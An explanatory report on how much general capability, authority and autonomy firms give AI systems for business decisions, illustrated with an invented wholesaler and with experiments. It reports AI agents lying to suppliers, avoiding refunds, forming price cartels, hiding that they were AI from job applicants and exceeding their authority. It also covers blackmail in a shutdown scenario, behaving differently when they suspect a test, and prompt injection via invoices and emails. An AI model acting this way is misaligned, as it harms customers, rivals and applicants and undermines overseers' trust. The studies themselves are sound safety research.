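# How Much General Capability to Allow in AI Systems That Make Business Decisions

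## What is being chosen when a company gives decisions to an AI system?

For decades, businesses have used software to make routine decisions, such as when to reorder stock, how to score loan applicants and what to charge for an airline seat. Each of those programs does one job, and its buyers know what the job is. A single general-purpose AI model, by contrast, can read a contract, compare suppliers, write code and, once connected to the company's systems, send money. A company that gives decisions to such a model has to choose how capable it should be, what it may access or change, and when a person must approve its decisions. Governments face a similar choice when they decide which systems to permit for which uses.

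Estimates of how many companies already give decisions to AI systems differ, mainly because surveys count different things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, estimates from a nationally representative survey that 18% of American firms used AI of any kind in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Two-thirds of the firms using AI used it only to augment tasks.

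In a survey of 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June, the consultancy McKinsey asked about agents, which it defined as systems built on foundation models that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their employer was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. These figures come from employees and executives describing their own firms. They most often reported agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, so the survey provides little evidence about agents that spend money or set prices.

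Deloitte surveyed 501 senior American business leaders from April to June 2026. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61% of them expected agents to run most of their processes by 2030 with little or no human involvement, but only 16% thought their processes were already ready for that.

### A wholesaler with two jobs to hand over

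An invented company will make the choices concrete. It sells plumbing and heating parts to builders, stocks 12,000 products and receives about 3,000 supplier invoices a month, averaging £800 each. A clerk checks every invoice against the purchase order and the delivery note, then pays it. A sales manager revises the price list once a week. The owners want an AI system to take over both jobs. (Real wholesalers have been slow here: Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026) places them behind the wider American economy.)

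A company could buy a specialised invoice-matching program and write a simple rule for prices, or it could do everything with one frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available. This involves three decisions that the company can make separately, rather than a single choice between less AI and more AI. It picks a model, and with it a level of general capability. It grants the system tools, data and a spending limit, which together make up its decision authority. It also decides how often a person must approve what the system does, which determines its autonomy.

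### Capability and generality

General capability is how well a system performs across many kinds of task, including tasks it wasn't built for. Generality is only the range of tasks a system can handle, regardless of how well it does them. A mediocre chatbot therefore has far more generality than a superb chess program, which can only play chess.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) is the best-known attempt to grade performance and generality separately. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The paper argues against a single finishing line for AGI and instead places systems on a grid. One axis measures performance against people who already have the relevant skill, except at the lowest level, where the comparison is with an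 unskilled person. The other axis separates narrow systems, which handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example, 2023 | General example, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard |
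| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

The scoring rule matters more to a buyer than the examples in the right-hand column, which newer models have replaced. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, so a system at level 1 overall may be at level 2 or even 3 on a few. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models wrote short essays competently but were still at the emerging level for most other work. The wholesaler therefore learns little about invoice matching from a model's overall level. It also can't tell from an excellent score on invoices what else the model could do once it has access to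 the bank account.

Test performance can also overstate performance at work. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert in principle but perhaps only competent in practice, because most users could not write prompts that brought out its best work. A percentile also does not measure reliability, meaning how consistently and predictably a system performs. Two systems may match the same share of invoices correctly, while one fails on a known type of document, which a clerk can plan for, and the other fails at random.

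Critics have found the scheme incomplete rather than mistaken. Its creators chose not to specify which tasks a benchmark should include or what proportion a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing definitions of AGI, credits the scheme with making generality explicit but finds that it still needs to specify how human percentiles translate into levels and that it has no set procedure for revisions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats the levels as a first step and proposes testing systems against a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities because, it argues, existing benchmarks miss much of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Anyone who wants to write "no system above level 3" into a purchasing policy or a law would first have to fill these gaps.

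### What the system may do, and who must agree

Decision authority is the decisions that the company permits a system to make or carry out. The wholesaler might permit its system to pay invoices of up to £2,000 from existing suppliers and to change any price by no more than 5% a week. Autonomy is how far the system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. An approval gate is a point at which the system must stop until a person agrees. With the same £2,000 authority, the wholesaler could put a gate on every payment, on one in twenty, or on none.

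*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for supply chains. Authority determines which decisions an agent may make, and autonomy describes how independently it makes them in practice. The paper also calls autonomy "orthogonal to capability", based partly on a simulation of the beer distribution game, a classic exercise in which the firms along a supply chain order stock from one another. Autonomy was only weakly related to costs, and more of it helped firms upstream but hurt those downstream. Costs in one simulated game are a poor measure of capability, so the result is weak support for a general claim, but it is evidence against assuming that more autonomy means better performance.

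The better argument is that one can build agents with high capability and low autonomy, or the reverse. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade autonomy by the role left to the user and treat it as a design decision. They point out that a highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. An agent with only a calculator can have high autonomy if it runs in the background all day unsupervised.

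The wholesaler could choose either case. Suppose it gives a frontier model read-only access to its contracts, invoices and sales records. The model recommends payments and prices, and the clerk and the sales manager carry out the ones they accept. The model has the highest general capability on the market but no authority to act.

Now suppose that it uses a one-line pricing rule instead. Only one rival stocks a particular valve, and because the wholesaler delivers faster, the rule sets the valve's price 5% above the rival's every night. The rival's own rule sets its price 1% below the wholesaler's. Each round multiplies the wholesaler's price by 1.05 × 0.99, or 1.0395, so after thirty nights a £40 valve costs about £128. Both rules have almost no general capability, and the price climbs because they act alone without a limit. The wholesaler could have prevented this with a price ceiling (less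 authority), by requiring approval for large cumulative changes (less autonomy), or with a system capable enough to recognise an absurd price for a valve.

The three settings can therefore be changed separately, but not every combination is sensible. Morris and colleagues argue that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but does not determine which level to use, and that the right level may be lower than the highest a model could support. Their table pairs full autonomy only with virtuoso or superhuman general systems, and lists autonomous personal assistants as not yet unlocked. Companies are already using agents that fall short of those capability levels.

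### A profile instead of a single score

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe systems that act more fully, grading them on four dimensions, each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it. Goal complexity runs from a single aim that the agent pursues directly, through goals that it must break into many subgoals and balance, to goals that it generates for itself. Generality runs from one speciality to the whole range of human cognitive tasks. They deliberately use a scale for generality instead of Morris and colleagues' division into narrow and general.

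Their worked examples show that a less general system can be more consequential. A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 on autonomy and 4 on efficacy but only 2 on generality, because it does nothing but drive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with access to tools, scores 3 on all three dimensions.

Efficacy is the dimension closest to decision authority. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain, an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades differs greatly from one that can execute transactions worth millions. They grade efficacy using a matrix that combines the agent's impact, from observation only to comprehensive, with its environment, which can be simulated, mediated (where people must turn the outputs into real effects) or physical. A limited impact in a physical environment gets a grade of 3, as does an intermediate impact in a mediated one.

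This works well for robots but badly for accounts departments. A bank transfer sent through a software interface is not simulated, needs no human intermediary and moves no physical object, yet it may be harder to undo than a robot's wrong turn. The paper describes the matrix as initial guidance and suggests speed, scale and reversibility as possible additions. Those additions would matter most for company decisions.

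### Operational, tactical and strategic decisions

Managers commonly classify decisions as operational, tactical or strategic. These categories are useful here because they differ in what is at stake, how easily the company can reverse a mistake, and how soon it discovers one.

Paying an invoice is an operational decision. The sum is small, the supplier will usually return an overpayment, and most errors show up in the month-end accounts within weeks. Changing a price list is tactical. The wholesaler can restore last week's prices in a minute, but it is harder to win back a builder who has opened an account elsewhere. The sales figures take weeks to arrive and mix the effect of the new prices with those of the weather and the housing market. Closing a plant, or in the wholesaler's case a depot, is strategic. It may shape the firm for a decade, reversing it means hiring and leasing again,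 and nobody can observe what would have happened had the depot stayed open.

Speed of feedback usually gets too little attention. After three months, the wholesaler has about 9,000 invoices on which to judge a system's reliability, but it may close only one depot in ten years. So any confidence the owners have in a system's strategic judgement must come from something other than its record in that job.

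The categories are weak where decisions are repeated or hard to reverse. If a system wrongly accepts a 1% surcharge on every invoice, the average error is £8 but the monthly loss is £24,000. The unit to assess is often the policy a system follows across thousands of cases, which can be tactical even when each case is trivial. A payment to a fraudster's account is also operational in size, but the money may be impossible to recover.

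The wording of an instruction also affects which decisions the system makes. "Pay invoices that match their purchase orders" is an operational job, while "Keep supplier costs down" leaves the system to work out whether to delay payments, dispute charges or change suppliers. Trumpler and colleagues write that as autonomy rises, people still own the goal, but the agent first takes over breaking it into subgoals and later interpreting what it means. A company can therefore hand over tactical decisions without listing them as part of the system's authority.

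### Who does the choosing

Economists distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the outcome. Real authority often lies with whoever has the information. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole introduced the distinction in 1997 to explain how subordinates can end up controlling decisions that formally belong to their superiors. If the wholesaler's finance director approves 300 payments in an afternoon from summaries that the system wrote, much of the real authority lies with the system, even though she has the formal authority.

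Several parties share formal authority over the system itself. The developer builds the model, sets the upper limit of its general capability, and trains in any restrictions. The deployer, here the wholesaler, chooses among the available models, connects the tools, and sets the spending limits and approval gates. Often a software vendor sits between them and sells a finished agent with a default level of autonomy that the customer may never think to change. The wholesaler's board decides how much its managers may delegate, and its directors have legal duties that they cannot pass to a machine. A regulator can restrict particular models, restrict particular uses regardless of the model, or require evidence before allowing either.

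A developer can test a model before release but does not know that someone will connect it to a payments account in Leeds. The wholesaler knows about the account but can test the model only on its own two jobs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that an agent's profile changes whenever someone adds a tool, a memory or a new setting, even if the underlying model stays the same, and they recommend reassessing each deployment regularly. A permission that names only the model would still apply, unchanged, if the wholesaler raised the payment limit from £2,000 to £200,000.

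## How do current AI systems behave when they run a business?

Researchers have tested AI systems both in simulated firms, where they can run the same year many times and compare models, and in small businesses that serve real customers and can lose real money. Most of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that designs both kinds of test, and nearly all of it concerns vending machines and small shops. The work still resembles the wholesaler's, since the agent has to find suppliers, agree prices, pay for stock and deal with complaints.

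*AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs* (Mudassir, Munir and colleagues, Harvard Business Review, 2024) describes an early experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o played the chief executive of a car maker in a simulation that 344 people also played. GPT-4o beat the best human players on most business measures, but the simulated board fired it sooner because it handled sudden shocks, such as a pandemic, badly. GPT-4o is long out of date, but later experiments with much stronger models have also found good ordinary results alongside odd and expensive failures.

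### The shop in Anthropic's office

Project Vend began in 2025, when Andon Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic describes the shop as a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told the model to make a profit on products from wholesalers and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers through the office messaging system. The trial lasted a month, according to The Decoder, and the shop lost money. Staff goaded the agent, nicknamed Claudius, into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

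The second phase went much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a business that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The improvement can't be attributed to the newer models alone, because Anthropic changed much else at the same time. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item, check prices with a web browser, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also made it research the price and delivery time of each new product before quoting, and counts this among the most effective changes. Anthropic reports no run of the old model with the new tools and procedures, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from greater capability and how much from better organisation.

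Adding a manager helped less. The manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash, set sales targets and decided on financial requests. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of a sale, while a discount costs only part of it. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Both ran on the same model, and Anthropic notes that they shared many blind spots.

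Most of the remaining failures involved people who were testing the agents' limits. A product engineer proposed agreeing in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person who had reported it as a security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to make the hire, and the pay was below California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee named Mihir was the real chief executive, based on a vote it had seen no evidence of. Wall Street Journal reporters did worse damage in their own newsroom, where the agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After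 Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

Anthropic suspects that many of these errors come from training models to be helpful, which leads them to make decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Claudius had become reliable with customers who acted in good faith. Most of the wholesaler's suppliers also act in good faith, but someone who sends a false invoice behaves like the engineer with the onions. Anthropic kept one approval step in the second phase. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so a person had to approve each purchase.

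### Shops with rent and staff

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven physical vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales of more than $14,000. In April 2026 the company opened an ordinary shop, Andon Market. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company set up the shop with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, $100,000, and a corporate credit card, and instructed an agent named Luna to run the business, including managing its two human employees. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to SFist (2026).

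Luna handled much of the shop's setup itself. It found painters and contractors online, instructed them by telephone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. It then failed at simpler tasks, forgetting to schedule any staff for opening day, ordering too many kinds of scented candle and at first scheduling too few workers for the weekend rush. It also did not always tell the job applicants it interviewed that it was an AI. Luna withheld this when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own account.

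In August, Luna, an AI store manager, fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and first had to be reminded of it. Many human managers would have made the same decision, but an agent that applies its own rules only when somebody mentions them is unreliable, because it will treat similar cases differently.

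It is hard to tell how independent Luna is. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post written in Luna's voice, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. But an agent's description of itself is weak evidence. Andon Labs legally employs the workers, and its staff handle personnel matters, including pay when Luna cancels a shift.

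Early on, the shop had lost about $13,000, and Luna calculated that it needed about $500 a day in revenue to break even. t3n's *KI-Agentin als Chefin* (2026) reported in September that the shop was still losing money, although its staff were content. These losses are a poor measure of Luna's management because rent alone is about $250 a day, the founders did not expect the shop to be lucrative, and there is no similar shop with a human manager to compare it with.

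Andon Labs' other real ventures have shown no clearer sign of profit. A second agent, Mona, brought in 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, according to the news aggregator Distill Intelligence, which does not give the costs. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models invent their own businesses and compete to make the most real money. Eight businesses displayed there, including one that prints funeral programmes, had each made zero to four sales and lost $18 to $503. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told executives that the AI performs better when the operation is simpler. According to Fortune (2026), the company's café and shop are messier than its vending machines because they involve contractors, baristas and city regulators.

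### A simulated year with a vending machine

Tests in real shops are slow and impossible to repeat, so most comparisons between models come from a simulation. In the first version, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), a model does simple tasks such as ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees over a very long run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or fell into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly linked to when a model's working memory filled up, so a larger memory would probably not have prevented them.

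The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is closer to real trading. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year, exchanging between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email and moves goods from storage to the machine. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The run ends if the model fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and may write to and trade with one another, but each receives its own score.

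Scores on Vending-Bench have risen quickly. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, compared with under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. By late September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first at $15,515 and GPT-6 Sol second at $14,428. Andon Labs reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, plus or minus $2,094, and the older Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937, plus or minus $1,181. With only five runs each, these results are too close to show which of the two is the better manager.

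The highest-scoring model also isn't always the best value. A simulated year costs about $810 in model fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Paying those fees out of the takings would shrink Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381.

Part of the improvement comes from better bargaining. OpenAI's older GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much. It bought cans of soda at $2.40 each, and it once paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, but the firm had closed. The leading models look for better suppliers or negotiate persistently, and several of them negotiate dishonestly.

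### Lies, cartels and unpaid refunds

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model when it wrote, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose. Several models lied by this standard in September. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price its own supplier had refused to give it. The competitor matched the false price. In another run, it cut the prices it had paid by about 21% and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's AI company, told one wholesaler that another's price was $2.45 when it was $2.55.

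In the same tests, GPT-6 Sol also kept goods that a supplier had never charged it for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 made it a policy to hide duplicate shipments and wrote this in its notes. If the system handling the wholesaler's invoices hid the second delivery when a supplier sent a pallet twice, the accounts would show only unusually low costs for that month.

Claude models also avoided refunding customers. In its end-of-year reflection, Claude Opus 4.6 listed "refund avoidance" as a successful strategy that had saved it hundreds of dollars, according to Claude World. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 paid out $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games. It deliberately ignored complaints from people who were due a refund, though it did not lie to customers directly.

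In the Arena, models also fixed prices, a practice economists had already studied in much simpler pricing algorithms. Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals into a cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and, several simulated months later, denied having done so. Inc. Russia describes a later contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched that price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded that it fine or disqualify Opus 5.

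Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. It broke 11 agreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. According to TechFeed, it abandoned one agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell Kimi K3 for a week. It identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later proposed price floors and dividing products between the machines.

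It also went beyond its assigned job by setting up a wholesale business, offering rivals discounts if they followed its retail prices, threatening a price war if they refused, and planning a second machine although its instructions covered only one. The instruction to make as much money as possible did not specify how, just as "keep supplier costs down" would not for the wholesaler's system.

### Fraud and blackmail in written scenarios

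Other researchers test how a model responds to a single situation in which breaking the law would help the company. *Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2024) asked language models to play the chief executive of a financial firm who could use customers' assets to repay the firm's debts. The title refers to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was convicted of fraud. Willingness to use the assets varied widely between models. It also changed with the chief executive's appetite for risk, the potential profit and the regulatory setting, largely as economic theory predicts. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, but the sensitivity to incentives is relevant to anyone who writes instructions for a business agent.

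*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested 16 models from several developers. In its best-known scenario, a model controls a company's email and reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Explicit instructions against such conduct made it less common but did not stop it. The researchers had deliberately removed most of the harmless options, and they knew of no case in real use. Anthropic has since announced research on how it reduced the behaviour in its models. The original scenario is now less reliable for testing newer models, which may recognise it because Anthropic published it.

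### Do more capable models behave worse?

Vending-Bench lets us roughly compare models because they all do the same job under the same instructions. The scores in the table come from the single-player version, and the information on conduct comes from both versions.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers, avoided refunds, organised a cartel |
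| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deceptive and power-seeking behaviour |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Below Opus 4.7 | Deception largely gone, fewer cartels |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Lied to suppliers, ignored refund claims, joined cartels in every Arena game |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, refused cartels |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a price floor and undercut it |
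| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, no cartels |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds, no cartels |

The Claude rows alone suggest a trade-off between profit and good conduct. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes that model as better behaved than Opus 4.7 but less successful. Opus 5 then earned more and behaved worse. Opus 5.5 earned less and no longer took part in cartels; it considered and rejected collusion about thirty times.

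The OpenAI results don't fit that account. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score and never lied, while GPT-6 Sol, only 7% behind, is the first GPT model that Andon Labs has caught lying to suppliers. Andon Labs calls the earlier GPT models its example of success without misconduct, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour over the price of water. However, Blockchain News reports that GPT-5.5 beat the more deceptive Opus 4.7 in the Arena in April with cleaner tactics. Weakness against adversarial agents, rather than honesty, could also explain Opus 4.8's lower earnings. A comment on Anthropic's own documentation, carried by Backlist, lists that weakness among the model's failings.

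In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 at every setting. In the Arena, it finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 and was the only one of the three to start price-fixing. In a further set of business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also wrote about six times as many emails to other agents, but this explains only part of the difference, because a larger share of its emails concerned coordination.

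Fable 5's results also show why a vending score is a poor measure of general capability. The model set a record on Blueprint-Bench, another Andon Labs test. Knowing whether misconduct rises with vending profits would therefore not establish whether it rises with general capability.

Greater capability appears to widen the range of misconduct a model can carry out. A system that forgets its orders, as the models of early 2025 sometimes did, cannot hold a cartel together for weeks or keep a false price history consistent. But whether a model uses such skills seems to depend more on its training than on its capability, since models with similar scores behave so differently. Dishonesty also does not explain the largest differences in profit. Opus 4.6 saved hundreds of dollars by avoiding refunds, while Astra beat it by about $7,500 without lying. False claims to suppliers can be more profitable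 than avoiding refunds. Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut from one supplier by falsely claiming to be a loyal, exclusive customer.

During 2026, laboratories' own agents also exceeded their authorised scope outside simulated businesses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, prompted by one such incident, of whether a model goes beyond its intended target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in normal use, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the result is consistent with Astra's record in the vending simulation.

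### Objections to the evidence

A common complaint about Vending-Bench is that it rewards the behaviour for which models are then criticised. Its instructions say that only the model's bank balance at the end of the year counts, and they do not mention honesty or the law. Nothing after the last day affects the score, so a good reputation no longer helps the model by the end of the year. A person playing a board game under these rules would bluff and see nothing wrong with it.

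The best reply is that GPT-6 Astra had the same instructions and did not lie. Companies also give managers annual profit targets without telling them that fraud is forbidden, and expect them to know already. An obvious experiment is to add a sentence to the instructions forbidding lying and price-fixing. *Agentic Misalignment* suggests that this would probably reduce the misconduct but not end it, although the models in that paper are now old.

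The setting is also artificial in that misconduct has few consequences. In the Arena, the simulated management accepted complaints but never intervened, whereas real suppliers share information, stop deliveries and sue. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers consider Vending-Bench a source of observations rather than a sound basis for ranking models by trustworthiness, and the small number of runs per model supports that caution. Results also change with the test. Anthropic reported in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, and within a week Andon Labs published its account of that model's invented quotes and broken agreements. TechFeed attributes the discrepancy to different methods. A buyer who saw only one of these results would have a misleading picture of how Opus 5 might behave in a competitive market. Some deception has also occurred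 outside simulations, when Luna withheld from real job applicants the fact that it was an AI.

The hardest objection to answer is that models often suspect they are being tested. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as market stabilisation. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to induce it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily others could detect an act rather than how much harm it would do, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

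A model can also behave better when it suspects it is being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test.

A model's belief that it is being tested can also distort measures of its competence. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, in a November run, spent its simulated year convinced that it was sitting an exam. It recalled details of the paper behind the benchmark, took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question, placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, and finished twelfth. The problem extends beyond Anthropic's models, since Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that OpenAI's newest model shows more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor.

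Petersson answers that people can usually tell a game from real life, but that nobody has shown that current models can. These simulations make a model look worse than it would be at work if it lies only because it believes that no real person will suffer, and better if it behaves well only because it believes that someone is watching.

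## When is a narrow system enough, and what does a general one add?

The wholesaler could rule out most of the misconduct in Andon Labs' simulations by buying a system incapable of it. An invoice-matching program can't invent a rival supplier's quote or organise a cartel, because it can only compare documents and then pay an invoice or refer it to a clerk. This is the appeal of minimum sufficient capability, the principle that a company should use the least capable and least general system that does the job well enough. The main objection is that companies employ clerks largely to handle cases nobody planned for.

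### Using no more than the job needs

A narrow system is easier to validate, that is, to test thoroughly enough before use to know how it will behave. Suppose a wholesaler's program pays an invoice when its prices and quantities match the purchase order and the delivery note to within 1%. The wholesaler can cover most of what can go wrong by testing it on a wrong price, a wrong quantity, a missing delivery note and a duplicate. A general model also reads covering letters and emails, so its inputs include anything anyone might write. The program's weaknesses are also predictable, so it is cheaper to supervise.

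Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a position paper from the chip maker Nvidia, that small language models are cheaper than large ones and better suited to AI agents. They define a small language model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device quickly enough to serve one user. In 2025 that covered most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. An agent calls its language model many times for small, repetitive jobs, such as filling in the fields of a payment request, and its developers write long prompts to limit a large model to the few abilities those jobs need. They argue that a small model trained for those prompts would be enough, and would be less likely to answer in a format that the surrounding software can't read.

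Nvidia's "Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates that running a model of 7 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than running one of 70 to 175 billion. It also cites an 8-billion-parameter model from Salesforce that beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. But the paper collects other people's results and tests no business task itself, and some of the small models it praises are Nvidia's own. The large models in its comparisons are also several generations old, so it shows that small models can outperform older large ones, but not how far they trail current ones.

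The saving may also be modest for a single firm. Belcak and colleagues concede that a company running its own specialised models has to keep the hardware busy and pay people to maintain it, and they consider the economic question unsettled. If a general model costs 30 cents an invoice and a specialised one costs 3 cents, the specialised model saves $2,700 on 10,000 invoices. Fourteen extra errors at $200 each would cost $2,800, more than the saving.

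Their method for replacing a large model suits tasks that a company performs often. The company logs its agent's requests, removes sensitive data, groups similar requests together and trains a small model on each group, using roughly 10,000 to 100,000 examples. The wholesaler would collect 10,000 invoices in a little over three months, but it closes depots far too rarely to train a model on those decisions.

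Narrow systems also give an attacker less to exploit. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a line in an invoice telling the system to use a new bank account. OWASP, a non-profit project that publishes lists of software risks, gives another example in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. An assistant that summarises a user's email relies on a plugin that can also send messages, so a malicious email can make it search the inbox and forward what it finds. OWASP suggests using a plugin that can only read, using a login that permits only reading, or requiring the user to press "send". Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that excessive agency ranks third in OWASP's 2026 list, up from sixth.

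OWASP published a separate risk list for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces it with incidents in which hidden prompts made office assistants leak data. The list came with the principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as granting agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. ThreatLocker, a security vendor, emphasizes avoiding autonomy where it adds no value.

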